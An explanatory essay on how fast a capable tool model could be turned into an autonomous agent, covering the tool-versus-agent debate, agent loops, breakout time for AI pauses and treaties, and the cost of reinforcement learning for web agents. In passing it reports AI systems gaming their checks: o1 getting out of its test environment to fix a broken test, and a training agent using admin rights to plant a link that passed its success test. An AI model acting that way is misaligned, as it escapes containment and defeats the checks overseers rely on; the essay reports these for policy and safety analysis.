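# How quickly a capable tool model can be made into an autonomous agent

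## Tool models, agents and breakout time

A tool model is an AI model that people use only to answer questions or produce other outputs on request, with a person deciding what happens to each output. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to their results. The same trained model can often fill both roles. Conversion means turning a tool model into a working agent by putting software around it, connecting it to tools, training it further, or combining these.

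How long conversion takes and how much code, data and computing it requires matter for two policy questions. A company or government that declines to build agents with a capable model may want to know how quickly it could reverse that choice if a rival built them. Lawmakers and treaty negotiators who want to limit agents need to know whether a limit would hold if capable tool models were legal and common.

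### Who chooses the next step

When a program crashes, a programmer using a plain chatbot pastes in the error message and gets back an explanation and perhaps a few corrected lines. The programmer decides whether to use them, runs the program again and returns with the next error, so the model helps throughout but doesn't choose any of the steps. If the chatbot has a search engine, the model writes a query, software fetches the pages, and the model may write a second query based on what the first one found. The model has then chosen a step or two, but those steps only retrieve information. With a coding agent, the programmer states the goal, and the model's outputs determine which files to open, what to change in them, when to run the program and what to try after a failure.

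"Choosing" is shorthand for a computation whose output names an action, and it comes in degrees. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a cut-off all the same, because they were cataloguing 30 agents on the market. They required four things of a system:

- It does most of a task on its own, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- It takes a high-level goal and reliably makes at least three tool calls towards it without step-by-step instructions.
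- It has write access to a computer and can select its own tools.
- It copes with loosely specified instructions and with new tasks.

A chatbot with search does not meet the third criterion because it changes nothing outside the conversation. The essay *What is an agent?* similarly distinguishes read tools, which observe the world, from write tools, which change it.

The difference can also be graded by what remains for the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role, from operator, who steers the system, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who only watches. On this scale *The AI Agent Index*, the website of the same cataloguing project, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which click and type on web pages, at 4 to 5. It puts agents for businesses at 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at 3 to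 5 once they are in use. This change matters for conversion because it shows how much a system's autonomy depends on the setup around the model.

Engineers have meanwhile settled on a simpler definition. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison once collected 211 competing definitions of "agent" on Twitter and long avoided the word. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopted this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The goal gives the loop a stopping point.

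### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

The distinction between tools and agents entered the debate on AI risk before there were capable language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. He debated the distinction by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketched a program that runs through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes against what the user wants and picks the best action. The program's last line was an instruction to report that action. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car.

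Karnofsky published the proposal in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute. The discussion page *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints part of it. He described a tool as software that calculates which action would best serve some aim and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and that a very capable AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and much safer, since people would see a plan and its predicted consequences before anything happened. He also allowed that users could gradually loosen their oversight, dropping a particular human check on the program's data-gathering once that check had proved reliable.

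The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a planner good enough to be worth consulting would work much like an agent internally, because it would need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some grasp of what its user wants. He also argued that people can't always check a tool's report. For example, a chess program's full reason for recommending a move is a search tree with billions of branches. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally gives advice and waits for a person to act. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without anyone approving each action.

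The two camps disagreed about safety, but they were closer on how easily a tool could be made into an agent than the tone of their dispute suggests. Tallinn had asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to do this by adding a main loop that keeps querying the predictor and carries out the results. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He didn't question the loop itself, but he was unsure how much the resulting agent could do, since a program that can only send packets of data might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with money. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction a likely reason for experts' lack of concern about AI risk, but that he no longer believed they had such reasons. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern took the other side of the argument further, holding that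 competition favours systems that act.

### The agent loop

Karnofsky's program works out a complete plan and then prints it or performs it. Language models arrived at agency by a humbler route. They output text, and some of that text can be a request to use a tool. Whether the request stays on a screen or takes effect depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. The scaffold also runs the agent loop, the cycle in which it shows the model the situation, carries out the action the model names, and shows it the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without the details it comes to this:

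```
history = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    if output requests a tool:
        result = run(the requested tool)
        history = history + output + result
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
```

Suppose the task is to fix a failing test in a small shop program. A test is code that checks other code, and this one expects a total of 110 where the program gives 100. The model first outputs a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the error message to the history. With that message in its input, the model next requests the file that computes totals. Once the file's text is also in the history, the third output is an edit that adds the missing sales tax, and the fourth is a request to run the tests again. If they pass, the fifth output contains no tool request, only a sentence or two saying what was wrong, so the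 loop ends. If the edit breaks something else, the scaffold adds the new error to the history and the loop continues.

At each pass the model took in text and put out text, as a chatbot does. The fifth line of the pseudo-code corresponds to Karnofsky's "execute". If that line instead showed the request to a person, who typed the command and pasted back the result, the system would be a tool again, though a tedious one to use. But the loop differs from Karnofsky's scheme in a way that affects how hard the conversion is. His planner settles everything before acting, whereas here each step depends on the result of the one before, and a mistake stays in the history that the model reads at every later step. A model that gives excellent single answers may still be poor at noticing, ten steps later, that its third step was wrong.

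Working scaffolds contain far more than eight lines. Codex gives the model instructions on which folders it may write to and when to ask the user for permission, and confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. It also has to manage the length of the history, which it resends in full at each step. If every step adds *k* words, *n* steps send about *kn*²/2 words in total. Reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the history keeps the model's own work roughly proportional to *n*. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter substitute. OpenAI has published the code that handles these engineering problems.

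### How models come to be usable in a loop

The loop works only if the model outputs sensible requests in a form the scaffold can read, and this depends on training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a description of a bug, it may continue with a fix or with three more bug reports, because either could plausibly come next. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns a base model into a chatbot or prepares it to work as an agent.

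Post-training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. For the shop program, the model could earn a reward when the test passes. To train an agent, both forms rely on trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with every action and result, like the five passes above. Developers can collect successful trajectories for a model to imitate, or have the model generate its own and reward the successful ones.

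Who can turn a tool model into an agent depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and train it further. The weights of most leading American models stay on their developers' servers. Outsiders can still build a scaffold that sends requests to such a model over the internet, but they can train it only as far as the developer permits, and the developer can cut off their access.

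### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long it takes to acquire a forbidden or held-back capability after deciding to do so. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the former deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb, and writers on AI have borrowed it for agreements to pause development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways of lengthening breakout times among its open research questions. For converting a tool model into an agent, breakout time is the time from someone's decision to have an agent until the agent exists. This definition doesn't specify what the person has at the start or what counts as an agent at the end, and every estimate depends on both.

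How long the conversion takes depends on what the developer starts with. It is quickest for a developer that already has a frontier tool model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day, together with its weights, its training software and the staff who built it. Someone who starts with a downloaded open-weight model also has the weights, but the model is weaker, and they may lack the staff and computers. Someone who starts with nothing must first obtain or train a model, which may take up nearly all of the time.

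*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post, shows how much this matters. It proposes setting the terms of a pause so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. One way to lengthen that time is to destroy the weights of the strongest models, which moves everyone's starting point back, but no further than the best open-weight model. The post put the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the leading models.

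The starting point also matters in a formal model of how long a country would take to catch up in AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country six months behind the leader when the leader halts. Catching up would take it 12 months, because it had relied largely on ideas that spread from the leader, and that help diminishes as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader, catching up would take 4.4 months, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. If both sides keep adding chips during the pause, the original 12-month estimate falls to 5.74 months after two years. Gan estimates the time to reach a more capable model rather than the time to convert a tool model into an agent, and the inputs are scenario assumptions.

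A capable tool model can also speed up its own conversion into an agent by writing the scaffold, devising practice tasks and helping to debug the training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues more generally that where AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with little computing power, so countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones.

The time needed also depends on what counts as an autonomous agent. The lowest standard is an agent that runs at all, meaning that its loop works, the model's requests are valid, and it sometimes completes simple tasks such as fixing a failing test. A higher standard is an agent that finishes tasks lasting hours or days, which requires it to keep track of what it has done and recover from its own errors. The highest is an agent that its owner would trust to act without someone checking each step, which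 requires evidence about how it behaves as well as a high success rate. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a product meets this last standard. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 systems they studied. Estimates may therefore range from an afternoon for a frontier developer to build an agent that merely runs to years for a newcomer to build one that can be trusted, without any disagreement about the facts.

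As of December 2026, hardly any developer is at the first of these starting points. Developers already train their leading models to use tools and sell them as agents. Of the 30 systems in the index, 24 came out or received major agent features in 2024 and 2025, and Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 run on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier model that is only a tool is therefore largely hypothetical. It would exist if a developer left the training for agency out of its next model, by choice or because a law or treaty required it to. It is still unsettled how much time that restraint would gain, and against whom.

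## The view that conversion is almost free

Some people think that leaving agency out of a capable model would barely delay agents. They argue mainly from what a good tool must already contain, and some of them were writing before language models could do much. They make several separate arguments, not all of which are about how easy conversion would be.

### From advice to action

Suppose a system can name the best next action in any situation someone describes to it. Carrying out that action then takes only a short program that passes the answer to a command line, a web browser or a laboratory's order form, so whoever owns the system already has nearly all of an agent.

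Karnofsky's distinction between calculating an action and executing it, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, supports this conclusion, although he drew it to defend tools. Programmers who can set a planner to report its chosen action can just as easily switch it back to executing that action. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that building a planner and building an agent take nearly the same skills, much as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company. If so, a team that has built the planner would need no new kind of expertise to build the agent.

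The argument got its fullest airing in September 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky debated it in a long written conversation. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, imagined a planner that takes any situation and any goal, fictional ones included, and writes out a plan. Such a system only solves hypothetical problems, so it seemed to him different in kind from an agent pursuing goals in its own surroundings. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer. But an operator could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical, he replied, and with no internal change the planner would be producing plans for the real world. Nor could he see what human hands added. If a system designs a molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether software sends the DNA sequence straight to a synthesis lab or a person reads it and retypes it into an email. In a commentary on the exchange, Scott Alexander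 (2022), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, picked out the phrase that sums up the position: the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous agent. (A shell command is an instruction typed to a computer's operating system.)

Conversion would be almost free for the planner that Ngo imagined, because he stipulated that its plans were good. A real model often proposes a good action, but an agent needs one at every step of a long task, in circumstances that its own earlier actions have partly created, and even a small error rate compounds. Ngo also argued that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at interpreting the data and still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because long memory had never helped it in training. For the same reason, he expected systems that only answer questions to lack many of the traits needed to pursue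 a goal.

Yudkowsky answered by citing Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. As he remembered it, the model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and could then handle passages of about 4,000. After that tenfold increase in length, a hundredfold increase would not surprise him, though it would surprise Ngo a little. Both men expected general ability to bring some persistence without extra work. Experiments would have to show how much, and how much work the last step to an autonomous agent takes depends heavily on the result.

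The single line of code also leaves out work that a tool's user does without noticing. The essay *Decomposing Agency* divides agency into four parts: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. In its example, someone wants a cup of tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and decides to go downstairs and put it on. A shell command gives a model the capacity to act, and an instruction can give it a goal. Awareness of the situation is harder to add. A programmer who pastes an error message into a chatbot has already noticed the failure, judged which message matters, and left out the irrelevant lines. Without the programmer, the model has to do this itself, and its record of answering well-posed questions is weak evidence that it can.

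### Text as a record of people pursuing goals

Most writing records people trying to get something done. People in a thread about a software bug look for a fix, and a detective in a novel questions a witness to catch a murderer. To predict the next line of such a text, a model must capture what someone with that goal would do at that point. A very good predictor of human writing has therefore already learned to imitate agents. Anyone who wants an agent need only give the model the opening of a story about someone pursuing the desired goal, then carry out the actions it predicts.

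Gwern had regarded agent-like planning inside a pure tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, proved able to role-play agents after training only on text prediction. Gwern classes learning by imitation as a form of reinforcement learning from a fixed batch of data, and cites Decision Transformer, a system that selects actions by predicting how the record of a successful attempt would continue. In a later online discussion, a sceptic saw surprisingly little agency in language models, since they respond to a prompt and then stop. Gwern replied that it took someone only a few weeks, in June 2020, to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it autonomous. The fact that models stop after each response hardly makes conversion more difficult, because the agent loop sends the next prompt.

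Alexander takes the argument to its limit with GPT-∞, an imaginary version of GPT-3 that predicts perfectly. Someone prompts it with a description of the world today and a heading for a list of the actions that a malevolent superintelligent agent took in it. A perfect predictor would list exactly those actions, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. To act as that agent, it would need only a connection between its output and the world.

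That argument relies heavily on the predictor being perfect. A real predictor produces a likely continuation, and what people are likely to do often doesn't work. A model that predicts a beginner's debugging session well will reproduce the beginner's mistakes. Prompting it with an expert's session helps only if the model can work out what the expert would have done, and the training text may not contain enough to learn that from. For example, suppose someone makes a web page of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model predicting the page from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it, which is far harder. Finished writing is full of results like this and leaves out the failed attempts, but an agent needs to know what to do after an attempt fails.

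The command-line episode shows how soon somebody attempted a conversion and how little equipment it took, but it is not evidence that GPT-3 finished any useful task. Yudkowsky was confident that a real planner is one line away from being an agent, but he did not think GPT-3 was such a planner. During the 2021 conversation, he read and annotated a summary in which Ngo described him as believing that GPT-3 had little agency because it had memorised many shallow patterns. Further training can move a model from typical behaviour towards successful behaviour, but that training is then part of the work of conversion.

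### Plans that include an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, started from what a tool would recommend. His argument runs as follows:

- A user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources at the user's disposal, such as money, energy and influence.
- The tool is itself one of those resources, and a uniquely effective one.
- For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

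The more capable the tool, the better the plan of turning it into an agent becomes. The plan might not say this explicitly. A complicated plan might produce an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent's design. It might also have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect. The "want" in Armstrong's title is a figure of speech, since the tool only needs to rank plans.

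We should expect such plans in practice. Nobody can write down all the moves of a chess game in advance, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies, and most long projects are less predictable than chess. A realistic plan for curing a disease will include a step for looking at the results and deciding what to do next, and the system that wrote the plan is an obvious candidate to make that decision.

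One of Armstrong's readers argued that a finite request removes the problem, because a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would disobey if it set up an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit the plan itself, which may still make the tool an agent. He wrote that he could construct a toy case in which the top-ranked plan is to build the agent, but that working out how far this generalises to the real world was "a much longer project".

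This argument can't show that conversion takes little time and labor, because making the tool an agent is the best plan for almost any goal only if that is already true. Armstrong requires the plan to be realistic and to stay within the user's resources. If conversion took two years and a thousand engineers, a planner that accounted for this correctly would rank it below the alternatives for nearly every goal, such as planning a holiday. The argument does give a reason to think that users will keep seeing the suggestion once conversion takes few resources.

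### The planning overhang

In *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2024) noted that language models had become strong at planning and forecasting while remaining weak as agents. Earlier writers had expected developers to build weak agents first and improve them gradually, which would have given the world some experience with such agents before they became capable. Larks compared the result to a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it. An agent can query a planning model as easily as a person can, so every improvement in planners adds to what the first serious agents will be able to do and leaves less work for whoever builds one.

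In reply to a reader, Larks explained why the agent may gain more than people do. Suppose an advance takes models from slightly worse than humans at planning to slightly better. Reaching human level does little for people, who could already plan that well, but it greatly helps an agent that would otherwise have had no such planner.

Larks doubted that restricting agents while promoting tools would work, because researchers love making things and would build agents anyway. Larks tentatively suggested speeding up agents and slowing down planners instead, so that agents arrive before the overhang grows too large. In the LessWrong comments, one reader objected that a group which leads the way towards dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop when it stops. Another preferred to prohibit agents that maximise a goal and to meet the demand with scaffolded language models, and pointed to the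 scarcity of clones as evidence that a civilisation can forgo a tempting technology.

The overhang affects how capable a new agent would be once built, which is separate from how long it takes to build. Larks assumes an agent that can ask the planner sensible questions, judge the answers and act on them, but how much work it takes to build that agent is what is in dispute. If it takes a year, better planners may not shorten that unless they also help with the engineering. The size of the overhang also depends on what developers choose to train. In 2024 Larks could describe the leading models as simulating "a helpful redditor". Developers now train their leading models to use tools, so planning ability is put to use as it develops instead of accumulating. A rule that allowed planners and forbade agents would let unused planning ability build up again.

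### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) described a similar picture without the alarm. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, a strongwoman who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. Strength in this sense belongs to the person and machine together, and Barak proposed treating intelligence the same way. In his view, a model that has learned to continue any text is a general problem-solver with no goals of its own, and whoever drives it can use its ability. The driver may be a person or an AI agent, and developers might make that agent from the same model by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a well-chosen prompt.

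In the discussion below the post, Barak estimated that a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would consist of a forklift, the underlying model, that accounts for 99.9% of the computing, plus thin layers of adaptation. Most of the computing goes into predicting text because training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments. Text to predict already exists, whereas no developer could make that many adjustments by having the model act in the world and waiting each time for the outcome. If the prediction stage used 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), Barak's ratio would leave about 10²², a thousandth as much, for everything that makes the result an agent. An organisation far too poor to train the underlying model could therefore afford to turn it into an agent.

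Barak concluded that if many agents can use the same tool model, a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one with a single dominant AI, though not necessarily safer. A commenter replied that a text predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent" and that competition would push people to do it. The commenter cited AutoGPT, an early program for running a language model in a loop, as an example of such a conversion. Barak did not dispute that this was possible, and he had described the methods in his post.

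The 99.9% is an illustration from 2023, and it reflects how developers then divided their computing, not the minimum a good agent needs. Computing is also a poor measure of difficulty. A thin layer of training may need practice tasks that nobody has written yet, or months of trial and error by a few specialists, and neither shows up in a count of operations. Even in Barak's metaphor, the skill of driving the forklift has to come from somewhere else. His picture makes a strong case that the last step is cheap compared with everything before it, but a thousandth of a very large sum can still be a lot of money, and the fraction is not a reliable guide to how long the step takes.

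### What agents are worth and what they cost

Gwern's essay, often cited for the view that conversion is almost free, mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools. Part of the argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. In general, if people take up a share *p* of the time, faster software can speed up the system by a factor of at most 1/*p*, so the gain from removing them grows as the software gets faster. Users also want results more than advice. For example, they would rather arrive at a destination than receive good directions to it. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

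Gwern's argument concerns the rewards of conversion and doesn't establish how much time or money conversion takes. High rewards make it likely that somebody will convert a tool model even if the process is slow or expensive, while a quick and cheap process makes conversion likely even where the rewards are modest. The argument therefore helps predict whether a ban on agents would come under strain, but predicting how fast the ban would fail after a defection requires an estimate of the time and money involved.

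Gwern also claims that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations gets more out of each. This is hard to reconcile with the view that conversion is almost free. If acting improves a model's intelligence, a model that has never acted will have missed some of that improvement, and its owner will have to make up the difference after deciding to convert it. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Barak, replying to the essay, thought that prediction on fixed data was a hard method to beat for turning computation into intelligence, and that tools and agents would specialise. If Barak is right, a tool model has little to catch up on when it is converted.

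A more recent version of the view suggests that developers may do much of the conversion without meaning to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their makers intended. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If that is right, a developer who had trained a "tool" hard on difficult, many-step problems could turn it into an agent quickly, because most of the necessary training would already be done. A developer who had kept such problems out of the training would still have that training to do.

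## The view that a dependable agent is expensive

People who think dependable agents are hard to build usually concede that a demonstration is easy. In *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, a letter to programmers, the well-known machine learning teacher Andrew Ng uses a few lines of code to give a frontier model access to a disk, ask it for a game of Snake and let it take up to five turns. Ng calls the result "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable". He adds that hardly any of the agents businesses find valuable work this way, because they need much more scaffolding to guide them from step to step, though he expects them to need less as models improve.

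The dispute is about how expensive it is to make an agent dependable after it has been demonstrated. An agent that finishes a task half the time can look impressive in a video, but its owner has to check every result and redo half of them. For some work, such as paying invoices, even an agent that is right 95% of the time may be worse than none. Those who expect high costs argue that small error rates add up over a long task, and that training to reduce them gets very little information from each attempt.

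### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

If an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

The same formula gives the error rate that an owner can tolerate. To finish a 100-step task half the time, an agent can go wrong on about one step in 145, but to finish it 99% of the time, it can go wrong on only about one in 10,000. Raising the success rate on the same task from 50% to a dependable 99% therefore means cutting the error rate by a factor of 69.

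This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. The usual reply is that the agent loop lets agents notice and undo mistakes. If an agent works at 99% per step and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it leaves one uncorrected error per 1,000 steps on average, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. Repair works well where software can check the work, but it doesn't help with mistakes that no check catches or that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

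The assumption of independence also fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, normally runs each agent six times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, which took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, the OpenAI model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64.

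An owner who can identify the tasks the agent always succeeds at already has a dependable agent for those tasks. Retrying doesn't help with tasks it always fails, so the model or its scaffold has to improve. Much of the cost of making the agent dependable comes from the tasks it always fails.

### One reward after hours of work

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach a model skills it can't learn by imitation. Suppose an agent works for three hours, takes 200 steps and fails the final test. Its reward is zero, which doesn't show whether step 12 or step 180 caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

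One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), deals with the problem by repetition. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training makes every action in an attempt more or less likely in proportion to

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r* is the reward for that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, *A* is +1.73 for every step of the two successes and −0.58 for every step of the six failures. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem, and only over many attempts do the detours average out. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, however many hours of computing the attempts consumed.

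In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn from predicting text and from attempting tasks that it can only pass or fail. He estimates that each token of text provides at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. A pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may use 10,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem or a million for a software task that would take a person an hour and a half. Ord concludes that, for the same amount of computing, a model can learn between a thousandth and a millionth as much information from these tasks as from predicting text.

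Each attempt yields even less information as an agent becomes reliable. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, each result provides an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is one bit at a 50% success rate but only 0.08 bits at 99%, because an expected success reveals little. An agent at 99% therefore has little information to learn from in each attempt, although the hardest improvements are still ahead.

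Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a developer can raise them by rewarding partial success. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether the task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Teaching a new skill may take a great deal of information, but getting a model to use a skill it learned from text may take very little. The calculation therefore counts most against converting a tool model that lacks the skills an agent needs.

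In a second analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked at results instead of information. OpenAI had published two charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from thinking longer would take 10,000 times more training. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more training. He argues that developers had been able to multiply this training so quickly because they started from a very low base, and that multiplying it further would soon become impractical.

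In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, so Ord was reading slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one experiment, at much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same multiplication of computing power. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. The reply gives reason to doubt that the factor of 10,000 is fixed, but it does not solve the credit-assignment problem. Both sides also relied mainly on mathematics scores, and an attempt at a mathematics problem is far shorter than a day's work by an agent.

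### Practice environments and what developers spend

An agent also needs somewhere to practise. For the shop program, this means a working copy of the software, a way to restore it after each attempt, and a test that a wrong answer can't pass. Flaws in this setup spoil the training. When researchers at the software company ServiceNow and the Mila institute in Quebec trained agents to order office hardware through a web catalogue, one agent used its administrator rights to put a direct link to the order form on its homepage. This met the test for success, but the link stayed there for later agents, which then failed for reasons unrelated to their own training.

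Longer tasks make all of this more expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of measuring how long people need for 50 new 32-hour test tasks. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. A developer also needs thousands of practice tasks, which don't need a measured human time but do need a reliable check.

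Developers have disclosed few figures on their spending, and most of those cover reasoning or post-training in general. Ord thought reinforcement learning had added roughly 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on training it to predict text. DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that the reasoning training for R1 had cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for the underlying model. By December 2025, it was reporting that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, at least a hundred times the share in Barak's 2023 forklift estimate.

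Spending on environments is less visible. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 of them for V3.2, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had built over 20,000 synthetic tools to train its Kimi K2 model by July 2025. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Most of that money would go towards improving models at work they could already attempt, so the figure does not indicate the minimum cost of converting a tool model into an agent.

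### Training a small model to use websites

The ServiceNow and Mila team had seen how awkward this training can be. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues collected 32,000 successful trajectories from larger models and trained a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate them. In one comparison, the model that was worst at predicting the larger models' actions was the best agent. In another, the agent did best after training on 5,120 examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task, had stopped writing out its reasoning, and began every attempt at one kind of task with a click that its instructions had mentioned only as an example.

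The team suspected that the model was losing its ability to reason, and that it had learned only from situations the experts had been in. An agent that makes a mistake lands on a page the expert never visited, and nothing in its training covers what to do there. Imitating flawless trajectories is therefore a poor way to teach an agent to repair its errors, and the answer to the compounding argument depends on such repair.

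For their next study, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, added reinforcement learning. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, served as teacher and produced successful trajectories. The small model first imitated these and then practised on its own with GRPO. The team tested it on MiniWoB++, a set of 30 simple web tasks that take two to five steps, and on WorkArena, 33 office tasks that take three to ten. Some tests used familiar tasks with new details ("new goals" below), and others used tasks that the model had never seen. The success rates were as follows:

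| Agent | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| The 70B teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
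| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 64.3% | 42.1% | 55.7% |

On the simple tasks, the small model caught up with its teacher and with GPT-4o. On WorkArena, it matched the teacher only on tasks it had practised. Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing on those tasks because the model succeeded too rarely to earn much reward. Fourteen of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained unsolved after all the training. Even a 67% success rate is modest for tasks of two to five steps. If errors were independent, it would correspond to about 89% per step.

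Turning the model into an agent took little computing. The combined method needed about 6 exaFLOPs (6 × 10¹⁸ operations) to match the best result of imitation alone, which took about 11. Meta used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, over 100,000 times as many as the combined method, to train the small model on some 15 trillion tokens. But the results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and the best values changed with the amount of imitation training that came first. Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 configurations to find good ones. If each had used 11 exaFLOPs, the whole search would still have taken only about 2% of the computing Meta used to train the model.

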